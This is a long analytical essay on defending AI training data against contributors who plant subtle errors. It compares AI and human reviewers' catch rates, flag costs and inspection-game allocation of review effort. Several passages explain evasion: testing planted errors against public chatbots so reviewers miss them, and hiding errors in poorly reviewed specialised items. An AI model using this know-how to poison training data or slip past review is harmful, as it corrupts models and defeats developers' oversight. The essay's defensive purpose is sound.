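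The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, the best of three leading models caught about 50 percentage points more of the errors than the worst. Instructions also mattered. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors, about as many as a human reviewer in the running example. With detailed instructions, it caught 61% and wrote 21 short programs to check calculations, having written none before. The same instructions raised GPT-5.5's catch rate by less than one percentage point in astrophysics but by 17 points in machine learning.

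A model may also notice an error and not report it. Fang and colleagues found that their system sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A developer should therefore ask the model to list errors instead of giving a general opinion of the item.

### Reading every item

An AI reviewer that reads everything has a 57% to 73% chance of catching a single subtle error, roughly 40 to 50 times the spot check's 1.5% chance in the running example.

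The table below compares the detection probabilities, assuming independent misses. Its last column uses the 9% catch rate for subtle citation errors in astrophysics.

| Planted errors in 10,000 items | People read 500 and miss 70% | People read all and miss 70% | AI reads all and catches 57% | AI reads all and catches 73% | AI reads all and catches 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30% | 57% | 73% | 9% |
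| 3 | 4% | 66% | 92% | 98% | 25% |
| 10 | 14% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |

At the benchmark detection rates, the AI check will almost certainly flag at least one error from a contributor who plants three. Even at a 9% detection rate, it is about six times as likely as the spot check to catch a single error.

The assumption of independence has some support. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, finding one planted error in a paper barely predicted whether the system would find another there. But those errors were of different kinds, so the result may not hold if a contributor plants ten of the same kind.

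Litvak paid $0.30 per paper for GPT-5.5. The paid systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* cost between $0.33 and $2.41 per paper, with Skepthical the most expensive. At these prices, checking 10,000 items as long as a paper would cost between $3,000 and $24,100. Most training examples are much shorter than a paper, so the real price should be lower. Having people read 500 items costs $26,000, and having them read all 10,000 costs $525,000. But Refine.ink, a commercial AI tool in Litvak's test, cost about $50 per paper, or $500,000 for the batch.

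### The cost of following up flags

Someone still has to check the AI reviewer's flags, which can cost far more than the review itself. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers with no planted errors, about seven per paper. The judges called only 2.8% of the flags clearly false, and the rest were real faults in the papers or debatable points. At seven flags per item, a batch of 10,000 items would produce about 70,000 flags. If a specialist spent half an hour on each at Mercor's average rate, the bill would be about $3.7 million, seven times the cost of having people read the whole batch.

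GPT-5.5 made even more comments in Litvak's test, at 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many were correct, but the systems that caught more planted errors also tended to make more comments.

Short items should produce far fewer flags. In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), AI models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, marked mistakes in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. Each of the six runs included 233 short passages without mistakes, and the models wrongly flagged three passages across all runs, about 0.2% of the total. This case is unusually easy because the correct wording is fixed.

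*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes automatic checks on records from scientific literature, which are closer to a batch of training data, with errors planted in 15% of them. The checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were correct, which means they wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the sound records. In a batch of 10,000 items with only ten errors, the same checks would produce about eight correct flags and 250 false ones, so only 3% of the flags would be correct.

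| Flags on sound items | Number in a batch of 10,000 | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of items, as in the recitation transcripts | 21 | $1,100 |
| 2.5% of items, as in the literature records | 250 | $13,000 |
| Seven per item, as in the astrophysics papers | 70,000 | $3.7 million |

Honest errors add to the workload. If 2% to 6.4% of the items contain one, as in the two public datasets described earlier, the batch has 200 to 640 such items. A developer would want to fix those anyway, so checking their flags isn't wasted effort, but planted errors are a small minority of the flagged items.

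The developer could check only the most serious flag on each item. In FLAWS, where models ranked their suggestions, the planted error was among GPT 5's first ten 39% of the time, among its first three 19%, and in first place only 9%. Checking only the first suggestion instead of all ten would therefore reduce the work by nine tenths and the catch rate by more than three quarters.

Flags can also direct human reviewers to the items most likely to contain errors. When *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* ranked records by suspicion, the top 10% contained 64% of the errors, while a random 10% would contain a tenth of them. If people read the 1,000 items in that top 10% and missed 70% of the errors in them, the chance of catching any one error would be 0.64 × 0.3, or 19%. With 1,000 items drawn at random, it would be 3%. The 19% figure is probably too high for planted errors, because most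 of the errors that the checks overlooked were plausible values, and a contributor who wants to hide an error will choose a plausible value.

### How far AI reviewers share blind spots

A second reading by the same AI model seems to add very little. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeat runs caught no new errors, though changing the settings that control randomness might have helped.

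Combining different models catches more errors. GPT-5.5 alone caught 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, all the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. All eleven systems missed the other seven. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Some of the eleven were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap in what they missed. The rest probably comes from errors that are hard for any current model.

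Nguyen and colleagues' results look similar. Their best system caught 72% of the errors, and six models together caught 83%. The other five models added about as much as five independent reviewers would have if each caught only 10% of the errors.

Systems that work in different ways overlap less in the errors they catch. On the astrophysics papers, the correlation between the errors caught by Skepthical and by Claude Code was 0.27, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means they catch exactly the same errors. With catch rates of 71% and 61%, the two together would catch about 83%, compared with 89% if their catches were independent. For citations and numbers, the correlation was close to zero. Both systems used Claude models, so the difference seems to come largely from their procedures, since one read the cited papers and the other wrote programs.

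Human reviewers may still find things that no AI system does. According to a research abstract on the website OpenTrain, different AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Some of that overlap is harmless, because two reviewers who both find the real faults will agree. However, the abstract lists 16 weaknesses that AI reviewers share and humans don't, including limited knowledge of specialist subfields, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer of expert data.

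### Training examples are not papers

Many of the planted errors in these tests contradicted something else in the same paper, such as a number in the abstract that no longer matched the table or an equation that no longer followed from the one before. A reviewer can catch such errors by comparing two passages, without knowing the subject. But a training example is often a single page with nothing to compare it against. If a doctor writes the same wrong dose throughout, the reviewer has to know the right dose or look it up.

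This makes a false statement in expert data more like a citation error, the kind that AI reviewers caught least often. How often they caught citation errors depended on their familiarity with the field. Three models with detailed instructions but no way to look anything up caught 47% of the citation errors in machine learning and 17% in astrophysics. About a quarter of the difference was because more of the machine-learning errors were obvious to anyone familiar with the field. The rest was because the models caught more errors of every sort in the machine-learning literature.

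Developers buy expert data to teach a model what it doesn't yet know, so the model is likely to be a poor judge of the examples it most needs to learn from. It could still check many of the others, because spotting a mistake is often easier than writing a good answer, and a developer can give it reference works to consult.

Short examples are also easier to review, because a model has only one page to check and can solve the problem itself and compare the answers. A program can easily find the musician's altered note in bar 37 by transposing the original melody and comparing the two versions note by note. Claude Code caught 91% of the number errors in astrophysics by writing programs like this. An error in a legal argument or a diagnosis seldom allows such a test.

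Few researchers have planted errors in training examples. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues did so in *DONKII* (2023), but the errors were crude. The researchers emptied some answers, swapped others between examples and cut instructions in half. In other parts of the study, experts compared examples by hand, and even they sometimes overlooked crucial details and changed their minds in discussion.

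Real errors that experts have already missed may be a better guide to subtle sabotage. The economist Alexis Akira Toda, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), gave several AI models four published theory papers that each contained a known error. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result is far below 71%. Some of the models may also have seen discussions of the errors in training, which would have made the task easier.

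### An audit of deliberately defective documents

Poison Fountain is a web service that tries to damage AI models by feeding deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect their training data. Its documents are shorter than scientific papers and are not expert data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three people check 322 of these documents for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming commands. The checkers found at least one defect in 68% of the documents and agreed almost perfectly.

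Zhang and colleagues then gave the same criteria to six AI models. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three people scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reported defects in 65% of the documents, close to the human figure, but disagreed with the people about nearly a quarter of them. The models did worst on broken logic and misused commands, which a reviewer can recognise only by following the whole document.

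These scores understate how well the models detect defects. Kimi K2, the model with the highest kappa, gave the same verdict as the people on 80% of the documents and reported defects in 60%. These figures imply that it missed about 21% of the defective documents, a lower miss rate than most reviewers had in the paper tests, and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 items with ten planted errors would produce about 1,800 false flags, which would cost about $95,000 to check.

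The 21% figure also makes the models look better than they were. A model got credit for calling a document defective even if it misidentified the defect, and since most documents were defective, guesses were often right. Poison Fountain also generates its errors automatically and in bulk, and some are as obvious as scrambled word order. But the six models were small or freely downloadable, and a developer would use a stronger one.

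Simpler automatic filters offered almost no protection. A standard code filter kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because it checks a file's format, not whether the program works.

### Errors that the contributor has tested first

The models caught Litvak's first errors so easily that the test was useless, so Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes, before settling on the final 100. The 71% figure therefore depends on how hard Litvak chose to make the errors as well as on how good GPT-5.5 is. A contributor who hides errors deliberately can also make them harder to catch in this way.

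FLAWS gives some idea of how much a reviewer's catch rate falls when the planted errors it finds are discarded before the final test. GPT 5 wrote thousands of errors, and Xi and colleagues removed those that were invalid, too easy or impossible to insert, which left 1,358. They then told a fresh copy of GPT 5 that the paper contained an error and asked it to find the error. It found 53% of them, and Xi and colleagues discarded those. In the final test, GPT 5 caught 31% of the surviving errors it was given. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the final test used a different file format and more generous marking, but they suggest that one round of testing can greatly lower a reviewer's catch rate without bringing it near zero.

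Testing errors against a different model seems to help the contributor less. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors and removed those it could find, GPT 5 still caught 44% of the rest. Part of this difference may be because Gemini's errors were easier for nearly every model to catch. A developer who keeps its model and instructions secret should therefore retain some of its advantage, unless the contributor has found an error that all the models miss.

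People already test errors against models for legitimate reasons. *M-GATE* (2026), which measures how well models judge grammar and translation, asks contributors for sentences containing a real grammatical error that at least two models miss. Contributors test each sentence in an app before submitting it. *SciReview* has specialists write plausible conceptual errors and sorts them by difficulty based on which ones leading models miss.

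A dishonest contributor can do the same with a public chatbot for a few cents per attempt. In the running example's spot check, the contributor can't ask the human reviewers in advance what they would notice. Suppose testing lowers the catch rate on a contributor's errors from 57% to 9%. A full AI reading would then have a 25% chance of catching at least one of three planted errors, down from 92% but still far better than the 4% chance when people read 500 items.

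## Planting errors where review is least likely to find them

A contributor who plants errors can choose which items to put them in. So far, every item in the running example has had the same 5% coverage and, in most calculations, the same 70% miss rate, so this choice made no difference. Real batches are less uniform. The Guardian's reporting, as Casilli quotes it, describes people who correct Google's AI products in fields including medicine, architecture and astrophysics. A project that mixes such fields is unlikely to have equally good reviewers for all of them.

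### Two groups of items

Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 items are ordinary and 1,000 are specialised. Reviewers miss 70% of the planted errors they read in ordinary items and 95% of those in specialised items, which few of them understand. If they draw 500 items at random from the whole batch, coverage is 5% in both groups, and the catch chance for one planted error is

ordinary items: q = 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015

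specialised items: q = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If the contributor puts A errors in ordinary items and B errors in specialised ones, then

P(reviewers notice none) ≈ (1 − 0.015)^A × (1 − 0.0025)^B

Moving an error from an ordinary item to a specialised one raises its chance of escaping detection from 0.985 to 0.9975, so a contributor who knows the two values of q will put all the errors in specialised items. The chance of detecting at least one of ten errors is 2.5% if they are all in specialised items, compared with 14% if they are all in ordinary items.

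The same reasoning works for any number of groups. If the group with the lowest catch chance, q_min, has room for all D errors, the detection probability falls to

1 − (1 − q_min)^D

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses game theory to model an inspector who receives data that the inspected party may have manipulated to hide a violation. In this model, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises it, someone who decides to cheat also picks the method most likely to escape the inspector's test.

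The closest match to the two-group example is *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023). One player hides several objects among places that each have a limited capacity and their own detection rate, and the other player can search only some of the places. For example, a criminal organisation may hide illegal goods in warehouses, some of which make drugs harder for police dogs to smell. In a batch, each item is a hiding place with room for one error.

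*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) extends this to detectors that watch several places at once. The chance of inspecting each place is then not enough to calculate the result. The formula above has the same limitation because it assumes that reading one item reveals nothing about any other. A reviewer who compared ten examples about the same disease might notice a contradiction that no single example would show.

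### When few people can review the specialised items

Coverage can differ between groups too. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a paper on security checks, splits an item's chance of inspection into the chance that it comes to an inspector's attention and the chance that the inspector then examines it. Suppose the random sample includes 5% of the specialised items, but a reviewer with any background in the subject is free for only one in five of those, and the developer replaces the rest with ordinary items. Coverage of the specialised items is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, and q falls to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. If there are ten errors among these items, the chance of detecting at least one is 0.5%.

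| Where the contributor puts ten errors | Reviewers read 5% of each group | Reviewers read 1% of specialised items and 5.4% of ordinary ones | Reviewers read everything once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 14% | 15% | 97% |
| Items picked at random from the whole batch | 13% | 14% | 96% |
| Specialised items only | 2.5% | 0.5% | 40% |

Reviewers read 500 items in both of the first two cases. Moving 40 of those reviews from specialised to ordinary items slightly raises the chance of catching someone who picks items at random. Reviewers also find slightly more honest errors, if those are equally common in both kinds of item. A manager who judged the review by the number of errors found would therefore see a small improvement, even though the chance of catching a contributor who targets specialised items had fallen by four fifths.

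At 1% coverage, reviewers read only ten of the 1,000 specialised items. Even if the contributor put an error in all 1,000, there would still be a 60% chance that reviewers noticed none of the errors.

### Why the batch average is misleading

If reviewers read 5% of each group, the average chance of catching an error across the batch is 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.014. A developer who used this average would calculate a 13% chance of detecting at least one of ten errors, about five times the true chance if a contributor plants all ten in specialised items.

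The lowest chance of being caught can't be higher than the average, so the average sets an upper limit on the risk to such a contributor but no lower limit. If nobody reviewed the specialised items and q for the ordinary items rose from 0.015 to 0.0153, the average would stay the same, but ten errors among the specialised items would have no chance of detection.

The weak spot can also be much smaller than a tenth of the batch, because a contributor can hide ten errors in just ten items. Leaving those ten items out of review would lower the average coverage from 5% to 4.995%, a difference that no summary of the review would show.

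Test errors have the same problem if the organiser spreads them evenly. Of 20 test errors, about two would be in specialised items. Reviewers who miss 95% of errors would overlook both 90% of the time, but reviewers who miss 70% would overlook both about half the time, so the result would hardly separate the two groups. Putting all 20 test errors in specialised items would help only a little, because if reviewers caught one, their true catch rate could still be between 1% and 24%.

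An AI reviewer that reads every item removes the differences in coverage but not those in the miss rate. Even if it caught only 9% of the errors in specialised items (the average rate for subtle citation errors in the astrophysics papers), the chance of detecting at least one of ten such errors would rise from 2.5% to 62%, provided its detections were independent of the human spot check.

### What a contributor can learn about review

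To choose the best group for planting errors, a contributor needs to know only which group has the lowest q, not the values themselves. Specialists may be able to infer this from their own field. Someone who works on a subject that few people understand can guess that the project has few reviewers for it, even if the review process is secret.

Companies do try to keep other information from contributors. For example, reviewers on OpenAI's projects must not say why they suspect AI use. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox a termination letter that mentioned only a problem with the "authenticity" of the work. This is consistent with the rule, since the letter gives the general reason but not the evidence.

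The secrecy is incomplete, partly because journalists publish what they find. Cox's article lists several of the signs that reviewers look for. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. found a set of Surge AI's internal safety guidelines, which cover subjects including medical advice. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the raters on OpenAI's Project Lily flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. Those raters judge ChatGPT's answers, not other contractors' work, and Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team evaluates accuracy. Some contributors also learn the rules by becoming reviewers, as happened on Fowler's captioning project.

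All this information is about what reviewers look for, which affects the miss rate. The public accounts don't describe how companies choose the items that reviewers read, which determines coverage. If the choice followed a fixed pattern, knowing it would help a contributor more than any list of warning signs. Suppose reviewers always read the first 500 items of a batch. The other 9,500 then have zero coverage, and a contributor who knows this can put any number of errors in them without the spot check finding any. The calculations for a random sample no longer apply, although the average coverage is still 5%.

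If contributors receive a score for every reviewed item, they can also see how often reviewers read each kind of item. They learn less from payment. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, reports that US platforms generally pay workers when they submit a task, while Chinese platforms often pay only after someone has assessed and confirmed it. Workers paid on submission learn nothing about review from the payment, and those paid after assessment learn only that the task passed, not how closely anyone read it.

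Contributors would find it much harder to learn miss rates from their own feedback. Suppose someone has made 100 honest errors in ordinary items and 100 in specialised ones, and is told of every error that reviewers catch. At the catch chances in the example, that person would be told of an average of 1.5 errors in ordinary items and 0.25 in specialised ones. Even for the ordinary items, there is a 22% chance of being told of none, so silence would be weak evidence that a group is poorly reviewed. Low coverage makes each error less likely to be caught, but it also gives the contributor little feedback to learn from.

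People who pool their experience can learn faster. In the Slack channels that Cox describes, workers on these projects post examples and ask each other whether AI wrote them. *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a 2023 article by the journalist Josh Dzieza quoted in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), describes a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts in several countries, used ChatGPT for the work and said he got high marks for quality. Someone with several accounts sees several sets of scores. Neither Cox nor Dzieza shows that anyone has used such information to hide false statements.

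### Why the people who get caught are unrepresentative

The trainer mentioned earlier, who thought that only the most careless AI users get caught, spoke to Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist in June 2026. According to HuffPost Greece, she also said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against AI use and visibly tried to enforce them, but that she didn't think they could stop it.

She can't know how many careful people companies have caught, and she has an obvious reason to think that careful people are safe. Her claim is also about AI use, which leaves different traces from a planted error. But the account of the trainer who was promoted to catching AI use somewhat supports the idea that many rule-breakers are careless. In a part of the article that the forum user Infrapink reposted, his company, Outlier, used Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals.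 In those screenshots, he found ChatGPT open in other tabs and even folders whose names revealed its use.

In the two-group example, suppose a quarter of the contributors who plant errors know to use the specialised items, the rest pick items at random, and each plants ten errors. If reviewers check 5% of each group of items, they catch 2.5% of the informed contributors and 13% of the others. Informed contributors then make up only 6% of those caught. A developer who studied only the known cases would conclude that almost nobody chooses where to put errors.

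### Contributors who guess wrongly or can't choose their tasks

The 2.5% figure assumes that the contributor knows which group has the lowest catch chance and can put all ten errors there. Many contributors probably know less than that. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose project had constantly shifting rubrics and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. Dzieza, in a later article that Longreads quotes, writes of each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Many contributors also have little time to learn. According to an extract on Longreads (2026), Fowler was on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, an average of less than two weeks per project if they didn't overlap. But Bianet also interviewed a consultant for the Russian company Yandex who had spent two years on one project in a team of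 30, and someone like that could learn a lot about how review works.

A contributor who knows nothing about the two groups and picks one at random has an 8% chance of being caught. One who picks the group where review is less likely to find the error 80% of the time has a 5% chance. Partial knowledge therefore gives a contributor most of the benefit of full knowledge.

A contributor who guesses wrong about where review is weakest can make detection more likely. Suppose the contributor plants ten errors in specialised items, assuming that reviewers understand little of them, but the developer has hired reviewers who know the subject and miss only 30% of the errors in the items they check. With 5% coverage, the chance of catching at least one of the ten is 30%, about twice what it would be in ordinary items.

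Contributors often can't choose their tasks either. On the project that Bianet describes, the workforce tripled and people claimed new tasks within seconds, so nobody had time to compare tasks. A contributor writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes moving between teams and projects as managers suspended the work.

Random assignment protects the developer less than it seems to, because contributors can still choose which of their own tasks to put errors in. Suppose someone receives 40 tasks at random from the batch, four of them specialised, and plants ten errors. Four can go in the specialised tasks, but the other six have to go in ordinary ones, so the chance of detection is about 10%. Someone with 100 tasks would have about ten specialised ones, enough for all ten errors, and the chance would fall to about 2.5%. Random assignment therefore restricts contributors who do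 few tasks much more than it restricts those who do the most.

A specialist whose tasks all come from one field may not need to know anything about review to plant errors where it is least likely to find them. A developer who hires an astrophysicist will mostly want astrophysics from them. If reviewers understand those items least, every error the astrophysicist plants has the lowest chance of being caught. The problem is smaller when a project has many people from the same profession, such as the team of 40 social-work contractors described earlier, because some of them could review the others' work.

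When planning a review, it is still safer to assume that a contributor is well informed. *Inspection Games over Time*, a paper on inspections with limited resources, starts from the premise that an inspector who can verify only part of what an operator does must assume that any violation is strategically planned. The objection is that this exaggerates the danger from most people. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers did not describe trying to work out what reviewers would read. A developer should use figures closer to 13% to estimate how many such people it will catch, but 2.5% to estimate how much protection its review gives against a careful contributor, or 0.5% if it can't find enough people to read the specialised items.

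## Choosing at random what to review against a contributor who adapts

A developer who reviews 5% of each group has a 2.5% chance of catching a contributor who hides ten errors in the specialised items. The developer can raise that chance without paying for more reviews by considering how the contributor will respond when choosing which items to review. Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which an inspector who can check only a few things faces someone who chooses whether and where to break a rule. *Inspection Games over Time* distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody is trying to outwit the inspector.

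The subject began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. The other side can tamper with the whole collection to make a violation harder to find. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, let the inspector announce in advance how it would randomise. The other side can't openly threaten to cheat, because it has already promised to comply.

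*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reports that the early work paid little attention to statistics. That changed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which inspectors check the records of nuclear plants against their own measurements. The 2002 survey by Avenhaus and colleagues also lists uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

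### Making every group equally risky

Suppose group j contains N_j items with a miss rate of m_j, and reviewers read n_j of them, drawn at random within the group. The catch chance f(1 − m) for one planted error there is then

q_j = n_j(1 − m_j) / N_j

An informed contributor uses the group with the lowest q_j, so the developer wants that lowest value to be as high as possible. Whenever one group has a higher catch chance than another, moving a few reviews from the first to the second raises the minimum. The developer should keep moving reviews until every group has the same catch chance, q. Each group then needs n_j = qN_j/(1 − m_j) reviews, and because these add up to n,

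q = n / Σ [N_j / (1 − m_j)]

In the two-group example, the sum is 9,000/0.30 + 1,000/0.05, or 50,000, so 500 reviews give q = 0.01. Reviewers should read 300 ordinary items and 200 specialised ones. The specialised items make up a tenth of the batch but get two fifths of the reviews, because a review there is much less likely to catch an error. The chance of detecting at least one of ten errors is now 9.6%, wherever the contributor puts them.

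The developer can guarantee a 0.01 chance of catching a given error, and no other way of dividing 500 single reviews does better against a well-prepared contributor. Suppose the contributor puts each error in a random ordinary item with a probability of 60% and in a random specialised item with a probability of 40%. One review of an ordinary item then has a 0.6 × 0.3/9,000 = 0.00002 chance of catching a given error, and one review of a specialised item has the same chance, 0.4 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.00002. So 500 reviews have a 0.01 chance of catching it, however the developer divides them.

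| | 5% of each group | 300 ordinary and 200 specialised items |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of ten errors in specialised items | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Detection of ten errors in ordinary items | 14% | 9.6% |
| Detection of ten errors in items picked at random | 13% | 9.6% |
| Honest errors found, if 2% of items contain one | 2.75 | 2.0 |

Under the new allocation, reviewers find about a quarter fewer honest errors and are less likely to catch a contributor who picks items at random. If fewer than about a third of the people who plant errors know to use the specialised items, the developer catches more of them by reading 5% of each group. But that share can grow once contributors hear that a group is poorly reviewed and move their errors into it. When the chance of being caught is the same in every group, they gain nothing by moving their errors.

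### Where reallocation stops helping

The formula works only while no group needs a coverage above 1. The example reaches this limit at 2,500 reviews, which cover all 1,000 specialised items and 1,500 of the ordinary ones. Each error then has a 0.05 chance of being caught, wherever it is placed, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten errors is 40%. Reading all 10,000 items once gives the same 40% against a contributor who hides errors in the specialised items, but it costs $525,000 instead of about $131,000. To exceed 40%, the developer needs second readings of the specialised items or reviewers who understand them better.

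The formula assigns most of the budget to a group in which reviewers miss almost every error. If the miss rate for specialised items were 99%, it would put 385 of the 500 reviews there, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten errors would be only 3.8%. At 99.9%, it would put 485 there, for a chance of 0.5%. If reviewers notice nothing at all, q for that group is zero however many items they read, and a contributor who knows this can avoid detection under any allocation by placing every error in that group.

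In that case, the developer has to change something other than the sample. It could find a specialist or an AI reviewer that can check the items, or leave them out of the training data. If it dropped the 1,000 items and spent all 500 reviews on the other 9,000, the chance of detecting ten errors would be about 15%. It would also lose a tenth of its data, probably the hardest part to obtain. And dropping a group doesn't help if the blind spot is a kind of error, such as a missing drug interaction, that a contributor can put in many kinds of item.

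### How nuclear inspectors divide their checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it checks whether any of a plant's nuclear material is missing. In attribute sampling, inspectors decide only whether each item they select is right or wrong. *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) shows how to divide such checks among classes of material and applies its methods to a German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium.

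Making the classes equally risky means that a thief gains nothing by spreading a theft over several of them. Suppose inspectors choose their samples so that a thief who takes a given amount of material from any single class escapes detection with the same probability, β. A thief who takes only a third of that amount from one class escapes detection there with a probability of about β^(1/3). The chance of escaping detection in every class is the product of these probabilities. Whatever shares the thief takes from each class, they add up to one, so the product is still about β.

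But the items differ in size, and a thief needs fewer large ones. In one example from the study, a store holds 80 items of 100 grams and ten of 1,500 grams, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the theft of 5,000 grams. The game-theoretic solution is to check five of the small items and eight of the large ones.

A developer could adjust for harm in the same way. If one error in a specialised item did as much damage as two in ordinary items, the developer would want the chance of catching an error to be twice as high in specialised items. It would then read 286 specialised items and 214 ordinary ones. Ten errors in ordinary items would do as much damage as five in specialised items, and the chance of detection would be 6.9% in both cases.

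Spreading violations does sometimes help the violator. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with made-up but realistic figures for a uranium enrichment plant. The IAEA wants to detect the theft of roughly enough uranium for a bomb, and one cylinder of enriched uranium holds four fifths of that amount. Inspectors measure 44 of the plant's 500 such cylinders, so emptying one carries an 8.8% risk of detection. Emptying a second would almost double that risk, so the thief's best plan is to take the remaining fifth from the depleted uranium, where the risk is 2.6%. The total risk is then 11.2%, compared with at least 13.2% for taking everything from one type of material. In a second example, with plutonium, spreading the theft lowers the chance of detection from 90.8% to 84.6%.

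Something similar could happen in expert data if reviewers, by comparing examples, noticed a second error in the same subject more easily than the first. A careful contributor would then plant one error in each of ten subjects, and giving every single error the same chance of being caught would no longer guarantee the best result. The developer would have to search for the worst mixture of errors, as Bevill and colleagues do, and reallocate reviews until that worst case improved. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) combine a game of this kind with a simulated enrichment plant to decide how an inspectorate should spend a limited budget.

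### When planting stops paying

A low detection probability can still deter a contributor who has a lot to lose. Suppose a contributor gains G if an error goes undetected and loses L if reviewers catch it. The average result of planting one error is (1 − q)G − qL, so planting does not pay when

L/G ≥ (1 − q)/q

With q = 0.01, the loss must be at least 99 times the gain. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives an equivalent condition for a state that is considering breaking a treaty.

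The required ratio of loss to gain falls if the contributor needs several errors to achieve anything. Suppose ten errors work only together and catching any one of them makes the plan fail, and let G be the gain from the whole set. The probability of catching at least one of the ten then replaces q. When that probability is 9.6%, the loss has to be only 9.5 times the gain.

| Review | Catch chance for one error | Ratio L/G that deters one error | Ratio L/G that deters ten errors that work only together |
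|---|---|---|---|
| People read 5% of each group, errors in specialised items | 0.0025 | 399 | 39 |
| People read 300 ordinary and 200 specialised items | 0.01 | 99 | 9.5 |
| AI reads everything and catches 9% | 0.09 | 10 | 0.64 |
| AI reads everything and catches 57% | 0.57 | 0.75 | under 0.001 |

Suppose getting caught would cost a contributor $50,000 in future earnings. If every error is equally likely to be caught, the spot check deters that person from planting a single error for up to about $500, or a set of ten for up to about $5,300. A successful attack on a widely used model might be worth far more than that to someone.

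Deterrence also has a threshold, unlike detection. If ten contributors each submit 1,000 items, reviewers miss 70% of the errors in every item, and each contributor would lose 49 times what they could gain if caught, a catch chance of 0.02 deters all of them. Spreading 500 reviews evenly gives a catch chance of 0.015, which deters nobody, but 667 reviews, a third more, raise it to 0.02 and deter all ten. Real contributors differ in what they could gain and lose, so the change would be more gradual. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, ask how a treaty inspector should divide its effort among several parties and how much it needs to deter them all. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, apply similar reasoning to the states under the Non-Proliferation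 Treaty.

### Announcing the policy and keeping to it

If contributors never plant errors, reviewing their work looks like a waste of money, and the developer is tempted to stop. Contributors then have less reason to stay honest. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, both therefore end up choosing at random which batches to act on, the developer to review and the contributor to sabotage.

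Suppose ten undetected errors would do $1 million of damage, and the contributor would lose 19 times the gain if caught. An overall detection probability of 5% is then enough to make planting errors unprofitable. A 500-item check that is equally likely to catch an error in any item detects ten errors 9.6% of the time, so the developer needs to run it on only about 52% of batches, chosen at random. But a developer who decides batch by batch will pay $26,000 for a check only if it expects to avoid at least that much damage, which requires the contributor to sabotage about 27% of batches. The average cost to the developer is then about $275,000 per batch, nearly all of it from undetected errors.

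If the developer instead commits to checking slightly more than 52% of batches whatever happens, the contributor does best to stay honest. The developer's average cost falls to about $14,000 per batch, all of it for reviews. The developer reviews almost exactly the same share of batches as before, and all of the saving comes from the contributor knowing that the reviews won't stop.

The size of the saving depends on the invented $1 million, but the direction holds generally. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player who can commit to a strategy first does at least as well as in an equilibrium of the game without commitment. International safeguards already work this way. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) notes that various inspection systems tell the inspected party the procedure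 in advance.

The developer should announce how it draws the sample but not which items it has drawn. If errors are equally likely to be caught in every group, a contributor who knows each group's coverage gains nothing by choosing where to put them. Keeping coverage secret helps only when the chance of being caught differs between groups. The developer should still not reveal which kinds of error its reviewers tend to miss, and it should draw the sample after the contributor has submitted the work.

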